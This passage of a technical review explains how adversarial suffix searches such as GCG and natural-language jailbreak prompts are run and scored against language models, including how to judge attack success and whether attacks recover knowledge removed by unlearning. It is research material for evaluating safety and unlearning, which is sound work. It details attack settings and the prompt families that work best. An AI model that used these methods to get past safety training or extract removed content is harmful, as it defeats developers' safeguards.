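OpenUnlearning has the most support for scoring replies against reference answers. Several of its measures compare a model's reply with the known answer or compute the probability the model assigns to that answer. Users of garak and PyRIT can write their own scoring code, and a check for one place name takes only a few lines. AdversariaLLM's companion package, JudgeZoo, offers 13 automated judges, but they mainly assess harm or refusal. nanoGCG doesn't score replies.

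OpenUnlearning also comes closest to supplying control models. To test their measures, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, presented in different formats, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. The project has published more than 450 models. Researchers using the other packages can repeat a run on a second model for comparison, but they have to find or train that model themselves.

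garak offers a cheap extra check in the form of another dummy model, which repeats whatever prompt it receives. If a detector finds the "recovered" answer in that model's reply, the answer was already in the prompt.

No package in the table covers the whole job, but nanoGCG and OpenUnlearning work well together. A researcher can run nanoGCG's search on OpenUnlearning's models because both packages use the model format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

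### One run, from settings to log

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an unlearned model can still name the birthplace of one of TOFU's invented authors. The reference answer is the town given in the author's biography. The control is a model of the same size and type trained on similar biographies but not this one.

The researcher first asks both models the plain question several times. If the unlearned model already names the town, a search is unnecessary.

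Otherwise, the researcher gives nanoGCG the question and a target that begins an answer but stops before the town's name. By default, the search starts from 20 filler tokens and runs for 250 steps, trying up to 512 candidate suffixes at each step. The researcher also sets a random seed, which fixes the program's random choices.

When the search ends, nanoGCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss, along with the suffixes and losses from every step. To get an answer, the researcher adds the suffix to the question, collects perhaps ten replies from the unlearned model and checks each for the town. The researcher then gives the control model the same prompt the same number of times.

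Suffixes from earlier steps are also worth trying, since the one with the lowest loss doesn't always work best. *AdversariaLLM* tests the suffix at every step by default. It can also sample many replies to the same prompt, which shows how often the model gives an answer.

AdversariaLLM's log format is a good guide to what to save. It records the settings, the full conversation, the tokens the model received, the replies, the scores and the loss. It also records the computation used to find a prompt separately from that used to collect replies. This makes comparisons fairer, since GCG uses most of its computation in the search, while Best-of-N uses most of it to collect replies. For the birthplace test, the researcher would also save the reference answer and the control model's replies, so that someone else could check the verdict without repeating the search.

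### Why the same run can give different results

A chat template adds markers around each message. GCG suffixes act mainly through the markers just before the model's reply, so an error in the template could easily change the result. The AdversariaLLM team found that some templates on Hugging Face differed from the ones the models' developers used, and that some models had wrong or missing end-of-turn markers. Some templates also insert the current date, so the prompt changes if someone repeats the run the next day. Saving the full token sequence makes such changes visible.

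A suffix found by GCG may reach the model as a different sequence of tokens, because GCG chooses tokens directly, while a chat service receives text and splits it into tokens itself. For example, if the request ends in "capital" and the first token of the suffix is "s", the combined text is "capitals", which the service may encode as a single token.

nanoGCG converts each candidate suffix from tokens to text and back, and discards any that change. AdversariaLLM does the same for the whole conversation, which also catches tokens that merge where the suffix meets the surrounding text. On 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs, AdversariaLLM's filter rejected 56.4% and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%. The difference is small on average but affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to tokenisation, the stricter filter raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%, so two teams can run the same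 algorithm on the same model and get clearly different results.

These figures also mean that the search tests fewer candidates than its settings suggest. If nanoGCG's filter removes 55% of the candidates, a step that generates 512 tests only about 230.

A researcher with access to the weights can feed tokens to the model directly, so a suffix whose tokens change when converted to text and back can still reveal something about that model. But pasting the text into a chat window won't reproduce the result.

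Computers round the numbers inside a model, and how much they round depends on the format in which the user loads the weights. *Quantisation*, for example, stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. AdversariaLLM makes users choose the format explicitly, since it can affect how easily an attack succeeds. Rounding could also change which candidate the search picks when two have almost the same loss, and every later step builds on that choice.

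A model can answer differently when it processes several prompts of unequal length together, even if it always chooses the most likely token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AdversariaLLM paper reports that the standard software reproduced the answer from a single-prompt run 19% of the time, and AdversariaLLM's own version did so 71% of the time. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper also reports that answers from the new version agreed for an average of only 53 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with 71% of 256-token answers matching in full. Anyone comparing an unlearned model with a control should run both in the same way, ideally one prompt at a time.

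nanoGCG sets no random seed by default, so two runs with identical settings will usually produce different suffixes. Setting one makes a run easier to repeat, but the AdversariaLLM team warns that results can still vary between machines. A fixed seed also doesn't show whether the result was lucky. If one search out of ten recovers the birthplace, a report should give all ten.

Examples in the documentation can mislead as well. In one, Microsoft sets PyRIT's GCG search to five steps of 64 candidates, or 320 candidates, while Zou and colleagues' comparison used about 256,000. That is enough to check that the software runs, but a failure at that setting is almost no evidence about the model. In another, a suffix made for Phi-3-mini fails to overcome a refusal, but the code sends the request to a general-purpose connection without naming a model, so the reply may have come from a different model.

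Software updates can break older experiments too. Microsoft marks PyRIT's GCG module as experimental and advises users who depend on it to stay on one version. According to Rubinlake, PyRIT 1.0.0, released in July 2026, renamed core components and changed how the program stores conversations, so older scripts and saved results need converting.

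## How is the success of an elicitation attempt measured?

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attempt succeeds. The rate depends on how success is defined, and the same reply can pass under some definitions and fail under others.

In the earlier example, a developer trained a chatbot never to name Australia's capital. Someone adds a suffix to the request, with the target string "Sure, here is the capital of Australia". The chatbot replies, "Sure, here is the capital of Australia: Sydney. As an inland city, it settled a rivalry between two larger ones." The name is wrong, but the description fits Canberra. The table applies eight measures to this invented reply. The judge and rubric results are guesses because they depend on which model does the grading.

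| Measure | What it counts | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How probable the target string is | Success, since the target has become likely |
| Exact match | Whether the reply contains a chosen string | Success for the target, failure for "Canberra" |
| Refusal phrases | Whether any phrase on a fixed list appears | Failure, because of "As an" |
| Model judge | Whether a second model thinks the chatbot complied | Probably success |
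| Graded rubric | Refusal, specificity and how convincing the reply is | Perhaps 0.75 out of 1 |
| ROUGE-L | Words shared, in order, with a reference answer | 0.67 out of 1 |
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is right | Failure |
| Auditor's guess | Whether a reader can name the secret | Possibly success |

### Loss and exact match

The search already computes the loss on the target string, so this measure requires no extra computation. It shows whether the search is making progress, but it covers only the opening of the reply.

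A lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model is closer to producing the target. Suppose a target has two tokens and the software always picks the most likely token. If the target tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4, the loss is 0.93, but the model misses the target if another token has a probability of 0.5 at the second step. If both target tokens have a probability of 0.6, the loss is higher, at 1.02, but the model produces the target. The loss is a better guide when comparing whole methods. In Zou and colleagues' exact-string test on Llama-2, GCG succeeded far more often than AutoPrompt and had a lower average loss, 0.3 compared with 0.9.

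Exact match is a sensible test for memorised text, where the wording matters. It can be too strict for facts, because it rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. It can also be too lenient, because the prompt may have supplied the string. The *adversarial compression ratio*, a measure for memorised text, addresses this second problem by comparing the length of the prompt with the length of the text it produces.

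### Refusal phrases

The easiest way to score a whole reply is to search it for stock refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) lists 29 such phrases and counts an attempt as successful if none of them appears in the reply.

Most of the phrases on the list are common in refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". But the list also includes "Hello!", "illegal", "OpenAI" and "As an", so a correct answer that opens with "Hello!" counts as a refusal. Because the list includes "I do not" but not "I don't", the reply "I do not know" counts as a refusal, while "I don't know" counts as a successful jailbreak. An empty or garbled reply also counts as a success.

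*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared automated measures of jailbreak success with human judgement. Five people graded 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts, and the researchers took the median grade for each reply, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Counting a reply as a success when it contained no standard refusal phrase overstated success by 0.48 on average. This method also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A plausible reason is that prompts in odd encodings or rare languages often produce replies that contain neither a refusal nor useful content.

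### Classifiers and model judges

Most recent papers use a second model to score replies. HarmBench supplies a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify whether a reply carries out a given harmful request. JailbreakBench instead supplies a prompt for a general-purpose model, which then gives a single overall verdict.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Precision* is the share of the replies it counts as successes that people also count as successes. *Recall* is the share of the real successes it finds. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies, about 45% of which people had marked as harmful. The last column below, worked out from Gao's figures, is the success rate each judge would have reported for the same replies.

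| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Reported success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the replies came from the set its developers built to validate it. The other three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions. Even so, a range from 3% to 53% on identical replies is far wider than most differences between jailbreak methods. Newer judges can disagree widely too. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two of them gave success rates about 30% apart on two of the models tested. Gao also found that harmless text placed around a harmful answer can change a judge's verdict.

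Larger models make better judges. To compare scoring methods rather than models, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five of the six methods it tested on the same 27-billion-parameter model. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best at 92.3%. JADES's developers built that set of replies, but JADES also came first on a second set.

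Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most replies are failures. Mu's second set had 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's prompt classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but marking every reply as a failure would have been correct 77.9% of the time. About 35% of the replies that the prompt marked as successes were failures.

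*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Using 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models, it found that four judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average. However, the study labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. The near-chance result therefore applies to contested replies, although these matter most because a success rate counts only the replies that a judge flags. The selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Mu's second set also left out refusals and the judges did far better on it. Taking a vote among judges isn't a reliable remedy, because on some requests the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

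Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the judge's true positive rate (the same as recall), and FPR its false positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. The success rate that the judge will report, on average, is

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

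In their example, a jailbreak actually succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On model A, the judge detects 76% of the successes and wrongly passes 16% of the failures. On model B, it detects 90% of the successes and wrongly passes 30% of the failures. The reported success rate is therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, although the two are equally vulnerable. The formula also applies to a control model that never learned the withheld fact. For that model, $\alpha$ is zero, so every reported success is a false positive.

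Researchers can correct for judge error if they have human labels. Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false successes. Dividing by recall as well adds back the real successes the judge missed. For the HarmBench classifier in the table, the first step lowers 53% to 44%, and the second raises it to 45%, which matches the human figure. The match is exact only because the labels came from the same replies. On new data with a different share of real successes, the judge's precision would change.

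*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked its main judge directly against human labels. Two people independently labelled replies from the paper's own experiments, and the judge agreed with them on 94.8% of the 97 replies that had stored verdicts. In all five disagreements, the judge had wrongly counted the reply as a success, so its errors inflate the paper's success rates.

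### A graded rubric

StrongREJECT replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then grades from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The Sydney reply isn't a refusal. If the judge gives it 5 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, the ratings are rescaled to 1 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.75. A vague or incoherent reply would score close to zero, even though a search for refusal phrases would count it as a success.

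On the 1,361 human-graded replies, the rubric's scores differed from human scores by 0.08 on average, versus 0.09 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.58 for a check for refusal phrases. The close match is less surprising because Souly and colleagues designed both the rubric and the human grading, but StrongREJECT also ranked second on both sets in Mu's separate test.

The researchers chose the benchmark's 313 requests so that a person with internet access could write up an answer to each within an hour, which makes replies possible to check. However, the rubric contains no reference answers, so a false answer can score well if the judge model doesn't detect the mistake, as it probably wouldn't for an obscure birthplace.

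### Comparing the reply with a known answer

*ROUGE* is a family of measures for comparing a text with a reference, and unlearning benchmarks such as TOFU use it. One version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the Sydney reply shares four of its six words, "the capital of Australia", and scores 0.67, while the one-word reply "Canberra" scores 0.17. ROUGE is more useful for long passages, where no single word decides whether the text is right.

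For short facts, it is better to check whether the answer is correct. This requires an answer key, a rule for acceptable variants, and an allowance for luck, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. With these in place, accuracy is the only automatic measure in the table that reliably distinguishes a correct answer ("Canberra") from a wrong one ("Sydney").

Measuring accuracy also shows whether the elicitation method makes the answer worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks for this effect in two ways. They gave harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusals, and 171 harmless MMLU questions to GPT-4o. Neither model needed a jailbreak to answer, so any change in quality had to come from the jailbreak prompt. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality the most.

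*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) names the loss of accuracy that jailbreaking can cause. The researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. They found the loss across many attacks. The design suits research on withheld content because the questions have known answers and the researchers can measure what the model could do before it learned to refuse.

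In a hypothetical case, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before refusal training. After the training, a jailbreak gets it to answer 90 of them, 45 correctly. The success rate is 90% if any answer counts, but accuracy on the answered questions has dropped from 80% to 50%, a drop called the jailbreak tax. Because a jailbreak can reduce accuracy in this way, a wrong answer under one is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

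A model may reveal a secret without stating it. To measure this, researchers give a set of replies to an auditor, who may be a person or another model, and count how often the auditor names the secret. The Sydney reply could count as a success, because an inland city that settled a rivalry is a strong hint. But an auditor who knows some geography could name Canberra without reading the replies. The test therefore needs a comparison with auditors who guess without the replies, and it works best for secrets that nobody could learn elsewhere. It does not settle whether a correct answer proves that the model knew the secret.

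### How many tries count?

A prompt that usually fails can succeed if someone runs it often enough. If a prompt works with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A prompt that works 2% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 samples with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A paper could correctly report either 2% or 87% for the same prompt.

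Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. But they sampled 392 replies to each request with Generation Exploitation and scored the most promising one, while they sampled only one reply with GCG. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

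Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 supposedly harmful questions with no jailbreak, drew 50 replies to each with highly random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the 160 questions weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which explains part of the 83%.

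An average success rate also may not show how much repeated sampling will help. Suppose a prompt always works on two requests out of ten and never on the other eight. Its average is 20%, and more samples won't increase the number of requests it works on. Another prompt that works 20% of the time on each of the ten requests has the same average, but with 50 samples per request, it would almost certainly succeed at least once on all ten.

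Zou and colleagues compared models unevenly when they tested whether their attacks transfer. They took one reply per prompt from GPT-3.5 but eight from PaLM-2, and counted a success if any of the eight complied. The 36.1% they reported for PaLM-2 could correspond to an average success rate as low as 5.4% for a single reply, if every request had the same chance of success.

Sampling more replies also gives the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed replies as successes and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in 100 failed replies 99% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N sampling, which can draw thousands of replies, looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but became the weakest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several replies that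 the judge marks as successful for each request, instead of stopping at the first.

Repeated sampling also makes a lucky guess more likely. A model that had never learned Australia's national capital, and picked at random each time from the country's eight state, territory and national capitals, would name Canberra at least once in ten replies 74% of the time. For facts, the share of replies with the right answer is therefore more informative than whether any reply had it.

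The budget also includes the search for a prompt. Jain and colleagues propose limiting attackers by the number of times they run the model, and their own GCG searches used 513,000 runs over two models. A prompt found with that much computing isn't comparable to one a person wrote in a minute, even if both succeed equally often.

### Which requests, and which model?

For *per-request* suffixes, each made for a single request, the success rate measures how often a new search finds a suffix that works. For a *universal* suffix, made for many requests, the important success rate is the one on *held-out* requests, which the search never used. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix for Llama-2 worked almost as often on held-out requests (84%) as on its training requests (88%), so it had hardly overfitted.

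Held-out requests are a weaker test if they closely resemble the training ones. Souly and colleagues point out that about 5% of the instructions in AdvBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues used, ask how to make a bomb. A random split is likely to put versions of that request in both the training and held-out sets. With facts, a split by question can have the same flaw, for example if "What is the capital of Australia?" is used for training and "Which city is Australia's capital?" is held out.

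White-box and transfer results also need to be reported separately, and the choice of suffix can inflate a transfer rate. Zou and colleagues tested two suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone and reported the better result for each closed model. Someone without the test results wouldn't know which suffix to choose, so the average of the two results would be a fairer estimate.

A success rate means little without the rate for plain requests. In Jain and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Alpaca, another open model. Without a suffix, Vicuna complied with 5% of the requests and Alpaca with 95%, so the suffixes had a large effect on Vicuna and almost none on Alpaca.

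### What a report of a success rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Readers can't reconstruct it later unless the researchers saved every reply. To make a success rate interpretable, a report has to state:

- the rule for success and the exact judge, with the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, separately for each model and method in the comparison;
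- how many requests there were, where they came from and whether the search used any of them (with 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way);
- how many replies the researchers drew for each request, at what settings, and whether one success was enough;
- the success rate for plain requests with the same number of replies;
- whether the suffix was universal or per-request, how the researchers chose it, and how many model runs the search took;
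- which model the search ran on and which model produced the replies;
- for withheld facts, the share of correct answers, along with the same figure for a control model and, where possible, for the model before its developer trained it to withhold them.

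## Can adversarial prompts bring back content a model was trained to forget?

Adversarial prompts can get unlearned models to produce removed content, sometimes word for word. Measuring how much comes back is harder and requires four scores: the original model's, the unlearned model's on plain questions, the unlearned model's under attack, and a control model's under the same attack.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about an invented author correctly, 20 after unlearning, and 60 once someone adds a suffix. The suffix seems to have restored 40 of the 70 lost answers. The score most often missing is that of a control model that never read the author's biography but is given the same suffix. If the control gets 50 right, most of the 60 correct answers could come from guesses or hints in the prompt.

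### Suffixes trained on questions and answers

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, adapted GCG to unlearned models. They used NPO to make ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct each forget a different subject from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. One subject might be the writer J. K. Rowling. They then optimised one suffix over many questions at once, targeting answers that contained the forgotten facts rather than an affirmative opening.

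The researchers varied what the attacker knew. In the easiest setting, they trained the search on the test questions themselves. In a harder one, they trained it on other questions about the same subject, which GPT-4 had written, and in the hardest, they trained it on questions about different subjects. They also ran the searches on both the unlearned models and the original model.

The paper's abstract reports that suffixes recovered the knowledge in 55.2% of the questions without access to the unlearned model, and its introduction gives 54%. But the paper's results graph shows ROUGE-L recall (word overlap with the reference answer), not a share of questions. The largest gain over using no suffix was 15.25%. If both numbers are points on the ROUGE-L scale, the unlearned models already scored at least 40 of the 55.2 points without a suffix.

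Suffixes optimised on the original model worked almost as well as those optimised on the unlearned models, but slightly better when the training questions were new ones about the same subject. This suggests that NPO changed little about how the model responds to a suffix. The practical threat is limited, because anyone who has the original model can ask it directly.

The suffixes worked less well when the search did not include the test questions or their subject, but they still worked better than attack prompts written by GPT-4. These harder settings also provide better evidence, because a search that trains on the test questions uses the very answers it is supposed to recover, and the suffix may contain hints of them.

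### The Harry Potter tests

The Harry Potter books became a standard test of unlearning after Eldan and Russinovich published *Who's Harry Potter?*, which introduced a method known as WHP. It trains the model to replace names and terms specific to the series with generic ones. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) tested WHP and three other unlearning methods with LURK, a variant of GCG.

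Two of the methods, gradient ascent and NPO, left the models unable to write ordinary text, so the leak results cover only WHP and *task vectors*. With task vectors, the developer trains a copy of the model further on the books, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

LURK's target is an opening on the right theme, such as one that introduces a famous wizard and names Harry Potter. During the search, GPT-4o mini checks each reply for references specific to the series that are absent from the user's question. When it finds one, the search stops and a second model, o3-mini, checks the result. To and Le ran this on about 250 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. The table gives the percentage that drew at least one such reference.

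| Model | Original, no suffix | WHP, no suffix | WHP, suffix | Task vector, no suffix | Task vector, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

(The 0.04 is probably a slip, since one leak in 250 prompts would be 0.4%.)

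To and Le conclude that unlearning may hide knowledge instead of removing it. The increases are large, but four of the eight attacked models leaked more often than the original model did before unlearning. Unlearning can't have added knowledge of the books, so the suffix must also be steering the model towards the topic. The table has no result for the original models with a suffix, so the size of this effect is unknown.

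The scoring rule makes this problem worse because it counts any reply that mentions something from the series, even if the reply doesn't answer the question. In the paper's example, the question is about the Hogwarts houses, and the attacked model connects Hogwarts with Harry Potter and Rowling but doesn't answer it. The rule ignores names that appear in the question, but not names that come from the suffix or the target. To and Le had a suitable control, ICLM-7B, which was not trained on the books. They used it to judge how well each method had removed the text, but they don't report its leak rate under LURK.

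The most convincing result comes from prompts without an adversarial suffix. On Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning with task vectors reduced the model's distance from ICLM-7B on the measure of forgetting from 1.08 to within 0.006. By that measure the model had forgotten the books, yet it still referred to the series in 45.8% of its replies to plain prompts.

### Prompts in ordinary language

TOFU avoids some of these difficulties because the authors it covers are invented and each question has a reference answer. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the biographies of all 200 authors, then made it forget two of them, who account for 40 questions.

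The researchers tested four unlearning methods: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and AltPO, which lowers the probability of the original answer while rewarding a plausible alternative. They first scored each model on *forget quality*, which measures how closely its behavior on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained only on the other authors. A score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. SimNPO reached 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765.

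They then attacked the models with eight families of prompts. Some gave the model a role, claimed authority or imitated system instructions, and others reworded the question or presented it as text to complete. A person designed the families, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the individual prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The table gives success rates as percentages.

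| Prompt family | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Text completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Imitated system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct request | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
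| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

Before unlearning, the model averaged 87.5%, so on this measure unlearning had achieved very little. Role-play and text completion, which the paper calls knowledge routing, each averaged about 80%.

Direct requests also averaged an 80% success rate. These prompts do little more than ask the question and demand a full factual answer, which makes it doubtful that elaborate framing caused the other results. A success rate for the plain questions would settle this, but the paper compares the attacks with forget quality, a different kind of measure. The models may never have stopped answering, or the judge may have been too lenient.

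There is some evidence that the judge is lenient. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. When asked what one author's parents did, a model answered "architect" and "journalist". The reference answer was florist and game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. The judge also erred in the other direction, giving a correct disclosure 0.190, which counted as a failure. Ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but rewriting failed prompts gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

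Some answers are also easy to guess. As evidence that SimNPO had failed, the paper cites a reply that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. The reply that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, is much stronger evidence, especially because it repeated the reference sentence almost exactly. Two other audited replies reproduced long reference sentences word for word. A model is very unlikely to do that by chance, so at least some of the biographies had survived unlearning.

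Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them without an attack. If unlearning in English had left the facts accessible in other languages, the translated questions should have recovered many of them, but only 2.95% of replies passed the threshold of 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with a reference answer. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros may partly reflect the measure, since a correct answer in Japanese shares almost no words with an English reference. The model had also learned these facts only in English, and a small model may never have been able to state them in Japanese.

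### A suffix learned from other people's profiles

Someone trying to recover forgotten facts usually lacks the answers, which makes it hard to train a suffix. In *POPS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this by training the suffix on facts they do have. They tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had learned profiles of invented people and then forgotten a tenth of them through gradient ascent.

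POPS has a prompting stage and a training stage. For the first, the researchers took 50 questions about people the model was still supposed to know. They made a copy of the model, trained it on these facts and then made it forget them. This gave them a practice model with known answers, on which they optimised a suffix. The loss combined the error on the answers with a penalty for high perplexity:

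$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suffix}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \gamma\cdot\text{PPL}(\text{suffix})$$

They then added the suffix to questions about the people whom the real target model had been trained to forget. The search for the suffix didn't use those people's details, so the suffix can't contain the answers, as it could if it had been trained on the test questions.

In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own replies to the suffixed prompts, updating about 0.1% of its parameters. Any improvement at this stage therefore comes from the fine-tuning, not from a prompt.

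The paper's headline figure is the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{attacked}-\text{unlearned}}{\text{original}-\text{unlearned}}$$

By this measure, the full method recovered 82%, the suffix alone 70%, and GCG 48%, so the fair comparison between prompts is 70% against 48%. These differences are small in the underlying scores.

| Measure | Original | Unlearned | GCG | POPS suffix | Suffix and fine-tuning |
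|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (%) | 43.5 | 40.2 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| Fill in the blank (%) | 25.7 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.516 | 0.387 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.461 |

Unlearning had lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 3.3 points, so a gain of 2.7 points counts as an 82% recovery. The suffix scored 0.7 points higher than GCG. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Unlearning did more damage on the fill-in-the-blank questions, where the same formula gives a recovery of only 33% for the full method, 28% for the suffix and 15% for GCG.

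Gradient ascent also damaged the model's knowledge of people it was not meant to forget, and the suffix raised fill-in-the-blank accuracy on them by 3.2 points, compared with 3.1 points on the people it was meant to forget. Some of the recovery may be a general improvement in how a damaged model answers questions. The paper's results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the recovery of hidden facts.

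Li and colleagues also tested a simple defence, in which the developer trained the model to forget five paraphrases of each fact. This reduced recovery by the full method from 82% to 41%, which suggests that ordinary unlearning is weak partly because its training examples cover too few wordings of each fact.

### Why suppression may be shallow

Training an unlearned model on some of the removed data often brings back the rest, which we wouldn't expect if unlearning erased each fact separately. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose that unlearning adds a single mechanism, called an inhibitor, that suppresses all the forgotten material in certain contexts. In their account, the model still stores the facts, and anything that disables the inhibitor exposes all of them.

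They tested this by building models that should have several inhibitors. Suppose a developer wants to remove three groups of facts, A, B and C. Layered unlearning does it in stages:

1. Forget A, while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Forget A and B, while keeping C.
3. Forget all three.

At the first stage, the model has to learn a mechanism that suppresses only A, because one that suppressed everything would make it lose B and C too. The later stages add a mechanism that covers A and B, and then one that covers all three groups. Retraining the finished model on B should disable the two mechanisms that cover B but leave the one specific to A, so B and C would come back while A stayed suppressed.

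A small classification task gave the predicted result. Retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning didn't help in the other direction, where retraining on A brought accuracy on B back to 96%.

The researchers then applied RMU to a seven-billion-parameter language model, using multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Retraining on C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU but only 26% after layered RMU (chance is 25%). When they retrained on ordinary text about C instead of questions, the layered model's accuracy on A rose to 36%, so layering protected A only partially.

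These results support the idea of a shared inhibitor, although Qian and colleagues inferred it from behavior and didn't locate it in the model's weights. All their attacks changed the weights, so they didn't test whether layering protects against adversarial prompts, though they cite earlier papers that found unlearned models vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

A shared inhibitor would explain how one suffix can work on many questions, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, because a suffix that disables it doesn't need to contain any particular answer. But in the TOFU attacks, leakage scores under one unlearning method correlated only weakly with scores under another (coefficients from −0.02 to 0.29) across 320 matched combinations of question and prompt family. If inhibitors exist, each method seems to leave different gaps, though noise in the judge's scores would also weaken the correlations.

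Yuan and colleagues tried to make the suppression harder to disable by attacking the model during unlearning. Instead of searching for a suffix, which is slow, they add a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden states at one layer. With model weights $\theta$ and a limit $\kappa$ on the vector's length, the procedure is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\;\mathcal{L}(\text{forgotten answer}\mid\text{question},\,\delta)$$

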